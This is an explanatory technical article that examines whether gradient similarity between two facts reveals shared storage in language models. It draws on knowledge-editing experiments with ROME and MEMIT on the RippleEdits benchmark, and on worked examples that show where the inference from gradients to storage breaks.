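# Do gradient similarities reveal how language models store related facts?

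## What does it mean for a language model to store two facts together?

Gradient similarity is a score for comparing two examples. An example's gradient describes how a language model's parameters, its internal numbers, would have to shift to make the right answer more likely, and the score measures how well two such shifts line up. People use it to choose training data, to trace a model's answers back to the text that influenced them, and to study how models store facts. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* that facts held in similar parameters should respond alike when someone updates the model, and they used the similarity of two facts' gradients to measure how close their storage is. Whether that interpretation holds up depends a good deal on what "stored together" means. The phrase has at least three meanings, and two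 facts can be stored together in one sense but not in another.

### Facts, weights and loss

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A fact here means a prompt and its correct answer, which the model predicts, such as "The capital of France is" and "Paris". Researchers often write this as a triplet of subject, relation and object (France, capital, Paris). The prompt contains the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

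The model contains only weights, the numbers learned in training that turn a prompt into probabilities, so there is no table of triplets in which to look this up. GPT-2 XL, an older model common in this line of research, has about 1.5 billion weights.

The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are during training. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives the usual definition, in which the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. If the correct token is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. Training repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

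That direction comes from the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. An entry of 0.3 means raising the weight by a tiny amount raises the loss by 0.3 times that amount. A negative entry means raising the weight lowers the loss. Here we need the gradient of a single example, which Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) define in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They run the model on a prompt and its answer, average the loss over the answer's tokens only, and take the gradient of that average. For example, the input includes "The capital of France is", but only the model's prediction of "Paris" counts towards the loss.

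### Comparing two gradients

The dot product and the cosine are two common ways to compare a pair of gradients. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The cosine divides the dot product by the product of the gradients' lengths, where a gradient's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

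In a model with just two weights, fact A might have the gradient (3, 4) and fact B the gradient (4, 3). Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both gradients have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If B's gradient were a tenth as long, (0.4, 0.3), the dot product would fall to 2.4, but the cosine would still be 0.96. A third fact, C, with the gradient (4, −3), has a dot product with A of 12 − 12 = 0. Their cosine is therefore also 0, even though A and C are both quite sensitive to both weights.

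Existing methods differ on whether to compare gradients by dot product or by cosine. TracIn, which finds the training examples that influenced an output, adds up dot products over several checkpoints saved during training. LESS, which selects fine-tuning data, uses the cosine. Kim and colleagues explain that long answers would otherwise dominate because their gradients are larger.

GradSim, the score that Qin and colleagues proposed, is the cosine between the gradients of two answers' probabilities. Using the gradients of their losses instead would give the same cosine. For a single answer, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, with the sign flipped. Flipping the sign of both gradients and rescaling each one doesn't change their cosine. The rescaling does change their dot product, and it is larger for answers to which the model assigns low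 probability.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a vector for every token, the hidden state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, sum up what a layer does in one line:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

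Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector at the end of the prompt can receive information from the subject's name earlier on. The MLP, also called the feed-forward block, works on one token at a time and has two main weight matrices. The up-projection turns the token's hidden state into a longer vector, whose entries are called neurons. Each entry passes through a simple nonlinear function, and the down-projection turns the result back into a vector of the original size.

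Much of the research on fact storage focuses on the MLP. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that the MLP's first matrix holds keys, which respond to patterns in the text, and its second holds values, which raise the probability of the tokens that tend to follow those patterns. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the probing and editing studies that followed as strong evidence that models store facts in their MLPs.

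In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two GPT models process prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early MLP layers first add many kinds of information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject's vector. When the team blocked the last token from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by as much as 60%. They also found that the attention heads that extract the attribute often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights.

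Even a single fact is hard to locate in one part of a model. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched two 8-billion-parameter models for the smallest set of layers that still produced the right answer. For most of the facts they tried, the set had several layers with gaps between them, and at least one other set of layers could also produce the answer.

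### Editing one fact and watching another

A knowledge edit makes a targeted change to a model's weights to replace one fact. If the fact is written as a triplet of subject, relation and object, the edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. In the running example, from Qin and colleagues, an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria, and the researcher then asks the model what language DiCaprio speaks.

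A ripple effect is any change, wanted or unwanted, in the model's answers to other questions that follows an edit. This definition covers two narrower uses in the literature. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), which brought the term into the field, uses it for the further facts that should change if the edit were true. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses it for damage to facts that should have stayed the same.

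In the example, the model might still answer "English", which would mean the edit had not rippled to this fact. It might switch to "Arabic", which Qin and colleagues count as correct. Or it might answer "Syria", repeating the new object even though the question is about something else, an error they also observed. Counting "Arabic" as correct is debatable, because someone who changes citizenship does not forget English. DiCaprio's mother is a clearer case, because a new citizenship should not change who she is. Cohen and colleagues tested both facts that should change and facts that should stay the same, and the editing methods they tried averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy.

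### Three senses of shared storage

Do the citizenship and the language sit together in the model? The answer depends on the sense.

**Shared weights.** Two facts are stored together in this sense if the same weights hold the information for both. "Hold" has to mean more than "use", because almost every prompt runs through almost all of the weights. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) offers a workable standard. Removing the components thought to hold a fact should destroy the answer, and copying their activity into a run where the subject's name has been blanked out should restore it.

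Two facts can meet this standard and still change independently. For example, suppose a down-projection with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a single output handles both "The Space Needle is located in the city of" (Seattle) and "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" (German). The first prompt sets the two input neurons to 1 and 1, so the output is w₁ + w₂. The second sets them to 1 and −1, so the output is w₁ − w₂. With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, the outputs are 5 and 1. Deleting either weight makes both outputs wrong, but changing the weights to w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 4 raises the first output to 9 and leaves the second at 1. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, relies on the same algebra at full scale. It treats one down-projection as a store of many key–value pairs and computes the update that inserts a new pair while disturbing the others as little as possible. The two facts could also fail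 to share a pathway, if the rest of the computation for each uses different layers and attention heads.

Under the behavioural test of **coupled change**, two facts are stored together if changing the model's answer on one changes its answer on the other. Baser and colleagues illustrate this with an edit to a political fact that alters an unrelated musical one. The two facts need not have shared any weights before the edit. An edit writes a new output for one pattern of neuron activity. If the musical prompt happens to produce a partly similar pattern at the edited layer, it also triggers some of the new output. This can happen even if that layer had contributed nothing to the musical answer before the edit and the model recalls the fact by a quite different route. The changed answer need not be sensible either. If an edit linking DiCaprio to Syria changes the model's answer about which language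 he speaks, the facts are coupled whether the new answer is "Arabic" or "Syria".

**Shared pathway.** Two facts share a pathway when the model uses the same internal steps to get from prompt to answer for both. A plausible pair is "Betelgeuse is in the constellation" (Orion) and the same prompt for Vega (Lyra). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons tied to a relation, whatever the subject. For each of 12 relations, they switched off the 3,000 neurons most closely associated with it in Llama-2 models. For most relations, accuracy dropped on facts whose subjects had not been used to choose the neurons. Neurons like these could help the model answer both prompts without storing which constellation either star is in. That information may be in weights that are used only when the prompt names that star, in which case editing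 the model's answer for Vega would not change its answer for Betelgeuse.

The DiCaprio facts may share a pathway at the other end, through the subject. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) found single neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that seem to give access to what the model has stored about one person or place. Reversing the sign of the Obama neuron and amplifying it cut the score for recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 but barely changed recall about Trump. The effect held for 131 of the 200 names tested and was weaker in the other models. If DiCaprio has such a neuron, recall of both his citizenship and his language depends on it, but an edit later in the model could still change his citizenship and leave his language as "English".

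Logically related facts are not necessarily stored together. The standard example is *The Reversal Curse* (2023), which fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B". When asked for A given B, the models did no better than chance. Editing a model can likewise change the forward fact without changing the answer to the reverse question, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts.

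A model can also use different components to recall the same fact when the question is worded differently. Elhelo and colleagues looked for separate components behind the same fact in different formats, such as an open question and a true-or-false statement. In one representative test, on countries and their official languages, removing the components for one format cut accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy in the other formats, and on other facts, changed by at most 8%. Their search penalised components that served more than one format, so the result shows that separate components exist but not how many are shared. Still, if "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?" depend partly on different weights, then a similarity in meaning between two different facts is weak evidence that they share any weights.

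### Which measure speaks to which sense

Causal tracing gives the most direct evidence about shared pathways. A researcher corrupts a prompt, restores hidden states one at a time, and records which of them bring back the right answer. Hidden-state similarity, the cosine between the vectors that two prompts produce at a chosen layer, also gives evidence mainly about pathways, since it compares the prompts partway to their answers. Influence functions measure coupled change between a text and an answer by estimating how an output would change if one training example counted for more or less. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) treats gradient similarity as the simplest version of an influence function, with no correction for how gradients shift as the weights change. Gradient similarity is also mainly a measure of coupled change, because it compares the directions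 in which two examples would push the weights.

None of the four directly measures whether two facts share weights. Qin and colleagues need that sense of storing facts together, because they use gradients to represent where a model stores its knowledge. They therefore infer where the information behind two answers is stored from how those answers respond to small changes in the weights.

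## Why would similar gradients suggest shared storage, and where does the argument break?

Qin and colleagues use gradients to infer where a model stores facts. They begin with a short, sound calculation of how a small training step on one fact affects the model's answer to another. The weak point in their argument is inferring from this effect where the weights store the two facts.

### What a small step on one fact does to another

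For two facts x and y with one-token answers, g(x) and g(y) are the gradients of the log-probabilities of those answers. The loss on a fact is minus the log-probability of its answer, so a gradient descent step of size η on x changes the weights by η g(x).

Multiplying each entry of g(y) by the distance its weight has moved, and adding up over all the weights, gives the change in log p(y). That sum is a dot product:

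change in log p(y) ≈ η × g(x)·g(y)

The formula treats g(y) as constant during the step, but g(y) changes slightly. The resulting error is proportional to η², so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter.

The gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) from the earlier two-weight example have a dot product of 24. A step of size 0.001 on the first fact raises its own log-probability by about 0.025 and that of the second fact by about 0.024, which multiplies the second fact's probability by about 1.024. The log-probability of a fact with the gradient (4, −3) would stay about the same.

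Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derive the same formula for losses and build TracIn on it. They tested it on a network of 240,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. For 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual training steps had a correlation of 0.978. The network is tiny by current standards, but this is good evidence that the approximation works at ordinary training step sizes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still interprets a positive dot product to mean that training on one example lowers the loss on the other.

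*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) defines two inputs as similar if changing the network's output for one also changes its output for the other, regardless of where either output comes from. The paper starts with g(x)·g(y) divided by the squared length of g(x), which is the change in the output for y per unit of change in the output for x. This ratio depends on which fact the step is for. If g(x) is (3, 4) and g(y) is (0.4, 0.3), a small step on x changes the output for y only 0.096 times as much as the output for x, but a small step on y changes the output for x 9.6 times as much as the output for y. The cosine, 0.96, is the geometric mean of the two ratios.

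### Gradient similarity as a kernel

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs by taking the dot product of a description of each. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced a kernel that describes each input by the gradient of the network's outputs on it. The version computed for a real network at its current weights is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) applied this version to pretrained language models.

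A language model has one output score for every token in its vocabulary, so the kernel for two prompts is a table of dot products, one for each pair of tokens. The doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) multiplies this table by two more factors to get the change in log p(y). One is the gap between the model's prediction on x and the right answer, and the other depends on its current prediction on y. The result is again η g(x)·g(y). If we treat the log-probability of the answer as the model's only output, the kernel is g(x)·g(y). Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this kind of step-by-step analysis to study how fine-tuning on some examples changes a language model's predictions on others.

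The main theorem of Jacot and colleagues is a problem for inferring storage from the kernel. It covers fully connected networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where the kernel depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinear function and the scale of its random starting weights, and training leaves it unchanged. The kernel value for any two inputs is therefore the same after training as before, when the network has learned nothing. In this limit, the kernel shows how learning one thing will affect another, but it contains no information about what the network has learned or where it is stored.

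Real language models have finite width, and their kernels change during training, so some of the similarity between two gradients probably comes from what the model has learned. A high score alone doesn't show how much of the similarity was learned. A simple control would be to compute the same score in a copy of the model with random weights.

The kernel describes a single step exactly as well as the first-order formula does. For the kernel to describe a whole fine-tuning run, Malladi and colleagues require the formula to hold at every step and the gradients to stay roughly as they were at the start. In experiments on 14 language tasks, they found that fine-tuning often behaved this way when they phrased the task as a prompt with a missing word.

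The kernel also assumes plain gradient descent, under which coupling is symmetric. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) explains that the model learns as much about sample B from sample A as it does about A from B. But developers often train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. Malladi and colleagues approximate Adam's early steps by keeping only the sign of each gradient entry, and the corresponding kernel is not symmetric.

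In the two-weight example, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a dot product of 0. A sign-only step on the first fact raises both weights by η, which changes the second fact's log-probability by 4η − 3η = η. A sign-only step on the second fact raises the first weight by η and lowers the second by η, which changes the first fact's log-probability by 3η − 4η = −η. So two facts with zero gradient similarity can still affect each other, and in opposite directions.

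### Inputs and error signals

The simplest case for seeing what makes two gradients similar is one weight matrix W and one token. The matrix takes an input vector a and returns the output Wa. Backpropagation computes gradients by working backwards from the loss. At this output it produces an error signal δ, which measures how fast the loss changes with each entry of the output. The weight in row i and column j multiplies input entry aⱼ and adds the result to output entry i, so its gradient is δᵢaⱼ. The gradient of the whole matrix is the table of these products, called the outer product δaᵀ.

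Suppose a second fact has input a′ and error signal δ′. The dot product of the two gradients is the sum of δᵢaⱼδ′ᵢa′ⱼ over all the weights, and this sum factorises:

dot product of gradients = (a·a′)(δ·δ′)

The length of an outer product is the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the cosine factorises too:

cosine of gradients = cosine of inputs × cosine of error signals

If the inputs have a cosine of 0.9 and the error signals have a cosine of 0.1, the gradients have a cosine of 0.09. The gradient cosine is close to zero even though the layer receives almost the same input for both facts. It would also be 0.09 if the input cosine were 0.1 and the error-signal cosine were 0.9, or if both were 0.3.

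The layer's output for y can change a lot despite the low score. A gradient step on x moves that output by an amount proportional to a·a′, whatever y's error signal is. If the two input vectors have the same length, the output for y moves 90% as far as the output for x, but mostly in directions that hardly affect the probability of y's answer at the current weights.

The error signals can make the score negative even when the inputs are identical. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes one prompt with two different next tokens. The final hidden state h is the same for both, so the cosine of the inputs is 1. If the model divides its probability equally among M tokens, including these two, the dot product of the gradients at the output matrix is −‖h‖²/M. Their cosine is −1/(M − 1), or −0.1 for 11 tokens. The same computation produces both tokens, but raising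 the probability of one lowers the probability of the other.

A digit classifier in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* behaved similarly. After a training step on an image of a 4, the network gave more probability to the label "4" for an image of a 9, but barely changed its prediction for a 0. Because the network treated the 4 and the 9 as similar, learning one interfered with the other.

Real prompts have several tokens, and a transformer applies the same matrix to each of them. The gradient is then a sum of outer products, one per token, and the dot product of two gradients is a sum over all pairs of tokens:

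dot product of gradients = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ·a′ⱼ)(δᵢ·δ′ⱼ)

where i now runs over the tokens of the first prompt and j over those of the second. A six-token prompt and a five-token prompt give 30 terms for each matrix, and the score for the whole model adds up the results for all its matrices. The cosine no longer splits into two factors, and terms can cancel. If the two facts' last subject tokens contribute +0.6 and their last prompt tokens contribute −0.6, the total is zero, although the facts overlap in both places.

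### What a gradient step writes

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) proves that a prompt of n tokens produces a gradient of rank n or lower for any one matrix. The gradient is a sum of n outer products, and each has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector. A ten-token prompt can therefore change a matrix with thousands of rows and columns along at most ten independent directions.

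In tests on GPT-2 and Llama2-7B, the gradient's rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time outside the last layer. The tests used 100 prompts from CounterFact, a standard collection of prompts and replacement answers for testing knowledge edits. In the last MLP layer, the rank was 1 because only the final token's output there affects the prediction.

Most of the n outer products are very small. In GPT-2 XL, the error signals were large mainly at the subject's tokens in the earliest layers and at the prompt's last token around the second quarter of the layers, so a few pairs of tokens probably account for most of the similarity between two facts. A low-rank gradient can still be non-zero for almost every weight in the matrix, because an outer product has a non-zero entry wherever both vectors do.

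Katz and colleagues also work out how a gradient step changes an MLP. At the top of the model, the error signal is a weighted sum of the vocabulary's token vectors. The target token's weight is p − 1, where p is its current probability, and every other token's weight is its probability. Stepping against this signal pushes the output towards the target. The step adds or subtracts copies of the prompt's hidden states in the MLP's first matrix, and shifts the second matrix towards the vector for the new answer. The team call this "imprint and shift". When they edited a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", the imprinted vector corresponded to the word "team".

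To test this account, they built an editing method that needs no gradient. They ran the prompt through the model once and recorded the last token's input to one down-projection. They then took the outer product of that input and the new answer's vector, and added a multiple of it to the down-projection matrix. On 1,000 CounterFact examples, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as ROME and other established methods, but it did worse than ROME at carrying the change over to paraphrases and at leaving other facts unchanged.

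This success is evidence against using gradients to locate where facts are stored. The update depends on the prompt's hidden state and the new answer, and the matrix's existing weights don't appear in it. It can therefore write a new answer without any information about which of those weights helped produce the old one.

"The capital of France is" and "The Louvre is in the city of" have the same answer, so their error signals should start out closely aligned at the top of the model, regardless of where the model stores the two facts. The analysis covers only single edits by plain gradient descent, concentrates on the MLPs, and leaves out the normalisation steps between layers.

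### From gradients to storage

Qin and colleagues justify using gradients to represent storage by noting that they indicate which parameters are "responsible for increasing or decreasing the likelihood" of an answer. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. A fact's gradient marks the weights responsible for that fact.
2. If two gradients are similar, they mark the same weights.
3. If the same weights are responsible for two facts, the model stores the facts together.

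The word "responsible" is the problem in the first premise. A gradient shows which weights would change the answer if they moved, and these need not be the weights that produce the answer now. Suppose an output is w₁ + w₂, with w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0. Both weights have a gradient of 1, but deleting w₁ reduces the output from 5 to 0, while deleting w₂ changes nothing. In any linear layer, a weight's contribution to the output is the weight times its input, but the gradient of that output with respect to the weight is just the input. The gradient therefore measures how sensitive the output is to a weight, and finding out what the weight stores requires something more like deletion.

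The argument breaks especially clearly for the facts a model knows best. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the error at that token is −0.2. At a probability of 0.99 it is −0.01, and as the probability approaches 1 the whole gradient shrinks towards zero, even though the weights still hold the fact. Cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length, but the gradient's direction still depends on which wrong answers share the last 1% of the probability.

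*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar mismatch in a small network that sorts news articles by topic. Apart from its word vectors, the network had 21,222 parameters. Of these, 102 were biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Summed over training, the gradients for the biases were larger than those for all the other weights (627,206 against 559,142). But the biases changed much less (0.74 against 4.37), because different examples pushed them in conflicting directions and the pushes cancelled out. Leaving the biases out of TracIn made it better at identifying the training examples that mattered. Rescaling a model's weights can also change its gradients without changing any of its answers.

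The second premise is true if "mark" means only "are sensitive to". Two gradients with a cosine near 1 are nearly proportional, so both answers are most sensitive to the same weights. Charpiat and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks with a single output that use each weight in only one place. If two inputs have identical gradients in such a network, every internal activation that affects the output is also identical. That would be strong evidence of a shared pathway. But the theorem doesn't apply to a transformer, which reuses its weights at every token. Two different facts will also rarely have identical gradients.

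A low cosine between two facts' gradients is not evidence that the facts use different weights. A counterexample is the linear associative memory, a matrix that maps keys to values. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces the idea to work by Kohonen in 1972, and researchers now use it as a simple model of factual recall. As *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes it, the key encodes a subject and relation, the value encodes the object, and with orthogonal keys the matrix can be a sum of outer products, one for each fact.

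*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) illustrates the task with cities and their countries. Let Lyon have the key k₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and Marseille the key k₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Both are in France, so both have the same value, v₁ = v₂ = (1, 1)/√2. The memory is

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

which works out as a matrix with two identical rows, (1, 0) and (1, 0). It gives the right value for both cities. Every entry of W multiplies a non-zero input for both facts, so changing any of the four would change both outputs. The two entries in the left-hand column do all the work, and deleting either one damages both answers. The right-hand column is zero only because the two facts' contributions happen to cancel there. If v₂ were half as long, each row would be (0.75, 0.25), and deleting any one of the four entries would damage both answers.

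These facts share weights, but their gradients are orthogonal whatever the error signals are, because k₁·k₂ = 0. A step on Lyon adds a multiple of δk₁ᵀ to the matrix, which doesn't change the output for k₂, however large the step. This is the earlier Space Needle and Merkel example with a second output. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) gives the general rule that a matrix can store a new pair without disturbing the old ones if the new key is orthogonal to all the old keys. Real keys are rarely exactly orthogonal, and *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites work on how correlated embeddings affect the interference between stored facts.

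Now give Lyon the key (1, 0) and Marseille the key (0, 1). Each city has a column to itself, and they share no weights at all. The gradient similarity is still 0. The reason is that rotating the inputs to a layer, and rotating its matrix to compensate, changes how the facts are spread over individual weights but leaves every output and every gradient dot product for that layer the same. The dot product therefore can't show which individual weights two facts have in common. (In a real MLP the nonlinear function ties the down-projection's inputs to particular neurons, so the question of which weights two facts share still makes sense, but it takes another method to answer it.)

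The third premise holds if "responsible" means that deleting the weights would destroy the answers. But gradients show only that both answers are sensitive to the same weights, and under that weaker meaning the premise fails. Suppose a model has three weights, u = 5, v = 5 and w = 0. Its output for fact x is u + 3w, and its output for fact y is v + 3w. The gradients of the outputs are (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), with a cosine of 0.9. But deleting u destroys only x, deleting v destroys only y, and deleting w changes nothing. The facts are stored separately in u and v, while the similarity between their gradients comes from w. A gradient step that raises x by 10η also raises y by 9η, because most of the step goes into w. The high cosine correctly predicts that an update would change both outputs, but it doesn't show where either fact is stored now.

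A defender of the inference could object, with some force, that training would never have produced this model. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that a linear layer trained by gradient descent equals its starting matrix plus a sum of outer products, each combining a training input with its error signal. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same layer as a growing database, which responds to a new input by adding up old error signals, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. On this view, the trained weights are an accumulation of past gradients.

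If the three-weight model had started from zero and learned both facts by gradient descent, u and v would have ended up at about 0.26 and w at about 1.58. The shared weight would then supply about 4.74 of each output of 5, so the cosine of 0.9 would be a good guide to how the facts are stored.

That defence works only if the finished model's gradients resemble the training gradients that stored the facts, and in a deep network they may not. During training, the earlier layers change the inputs to later layers, and the error signals shrink and change direction. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) predict in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the influence of one example on another can peak sharply or change sign between stages of learning, and they confirm such shifts in a toy model. A gradient score computed on the finished model describes only the final stage.

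### Small steps and large edits

For small steps of plain gradient descent from the current weights, the mathematics therefore supports using gradient similarity to measure how much training on one fact changes the model's predictions about another, but it does not by itself show that the two facts are stored in the same weights.

Gradient similarity can miss even coupled changes when the step is large. Suppose that, when asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the model gives "English" a probability of 0.9 and "Syria" a probability of 0.0001. A small increase in the logit for "Syria" would barely change the probability of "English". If an edit to DiCaprio's citizenship also raised that logit by 12, the first-order formula would predict a fall of 0.0012 in the log-probability of "English". The actual fall would be about 2.85, taking its probability from 0.9 to about 0.05.

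Knowledge edits are often large in this sense, since they have to turn a very unlikely answer into the most likely one. Some editors, including ROME, don't use gradient descent to make their final change to the weights. Experiments are needed to test whether gradient similarity predicts the ripple effects of such edits.

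## Does gradient similarity predict which facts change together after an edit?

Gradient similarity partly predicts which facts change together. Qin and colleagues edited facts in two language models and checked related questions. The more similar the gradients of two facts were, the more probability the correct new answer to the related question usually gained, with a correlation as high as 0.85. But they found no correlation for facts that the edit should not have changed, and high similarity also occurred with some plainly wrong answers.

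### Six tests of an edit

The experiments use RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues' benchmark for testing knowledge edits. It has 2,000 edits based on facts that had recently changed in Wikidata, a public database, 1,000 based on random facts and 1,000 about popular subjects. The random and popular edits deliberately make a true fact false by replacing its object with another of the same kind, such as changing the capital of France to London. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average, divided among six tasks. The table shows the tasks for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

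| Task | Question after the edit | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Prince is now one of them |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now one of them |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe is now one of them |
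| Preservation | Who else is a sibling of Prince? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The first four tasks test whether an edit changes the facts it should, and the last two test whether it changes any it shouldn't. The tasks differ a lot in difficulty. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, accuracy on subject aliasing never fell below 86.8%. On logical generalization, accuracy after ROME edits to the model GPT-J was 53.8% for random facts and only 5.5% for popular ones.

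Some failures have little to do with editing, because many questions depend on a second fact that the model may not know (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *ChainEdit*). If an edit changes the university someone attended and the question asks which city they studied in, the model also has to know where the new university is. Cohen and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only edits that had worked and questions that had passed a check of the model's knowledge before the edit.

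### How ROME and MEMIT change the weights

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, which both treat MLP down-projections as key–value memories and write to them.

ROME changes one such matrix. Meng and colleagues first compute a key, k\*, by running short texts that end in the subject's name through the model and averaging the neuron activations at the name's last token. They then search for a value, v\*. If the MLP returned this vector at that token, the model would give the new answer. The search uses gradient descent, but it adjusts only the vector and leaves the weights alone. It also penalises changes to how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that the edit doesn't alter what kind of thing the subject is. Finally, a formula gives the new matrix in one step:

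new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C represents how common each direction is among the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the update along the common directions, so the edit changes other memories less.

The formula also gives the effect on any other token. If that token's key is k, the layer's output there moves by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

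The fraction is the share of the edit that also applies to the second fact, and it equals 1 when the two keys are the same. It depends on the keys and C but not on the second fact's answer.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). MEMIT searches for a target hidden state at the last of these layers, then updates the layers in order from the lowest. The update to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current and target hidden states, the update to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, where the update is meant to close the rest.

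According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME and MEMIT differ mainly in their constraints. ROME requires the matrix to return v\* exactly, while MEMIT minimises a sum of squared errors over the new and old memories. With a single new memory, a MEMIT layer therefore moves a fraction q/(1 + q) of the requested distance, where q measures how unusual the new key is compared with the old ones. If q is 4, the layer moves 80% of the way. This compromise lets MEMIT insert thousands of facts at once.

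### The score and the correlations

For an edited fact with prompt qₓ and old answer aₓ, and a related fact with prompt q_y and old answer a_y, the score is

GradSim = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

where ∇ means the gradient over all the model's weights before the edit. For a single pair of answers, log-probabilities or losses would give the same cosine, including losses averaged over an answer's tokens. The choice does matter when someone averages gradients over several prompts before comparing them. In an average of ∇P, a prompt whose answer has probability 0.9 counts 900 times as much as one at 0.001, relative to an average of ∇log P.

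Qin and colleagues compared GradSim with three outcomes:

- The absolute gain is the rise in the log-probability of the correct new answer to the related question.
- The relative gain divides this by the rise for the edited fact itself.
- The exact match rate is the proportion of correct answers when the model generates text.

Qin and colleagues' poster gives the correlations for the four tasks on which answers should change. In each cell below, the first number is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the second is the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order.

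| Outcome | LLaMA-2 7B, ROME | LLaMA-2 7B, MEMIT | GPT-2 XL, ROME | LLaMA-2 7B, ROME, recent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.45 |
| Relative gain | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.11 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.64 | 0.10 / 0.46 |
| Exact match rate | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.55 | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.50 |

The headline figure of 0.85 is the highest of these twelve Pearson correlations. The other three for relative gain are close to zero, although their rank correlations are moderate. This is likely because relative gain is the related fact's gain in log-probability divided by the edited fact's, which can be very large when the edited fact barely changes. Gains of 5 and 10 give a ratio of 0.5, but gains of 0.5 and 0.01 give a ratio of 50, and a few points like that can badly distort a Pearson correlation. The rank correlations, which range from 0.45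 to 0.81, are probably the fairer summary.

GradSim is a weak predictor of the size of a change. In LLaMA-2 7B edited with ROME, the fitted line for absolute gain rises by 2.8 for each extra 0.1 of GradSim, but in GPT-2 XL it rises by only 0.3. This is expected, since a cosine contains no information about how large the edit will be.

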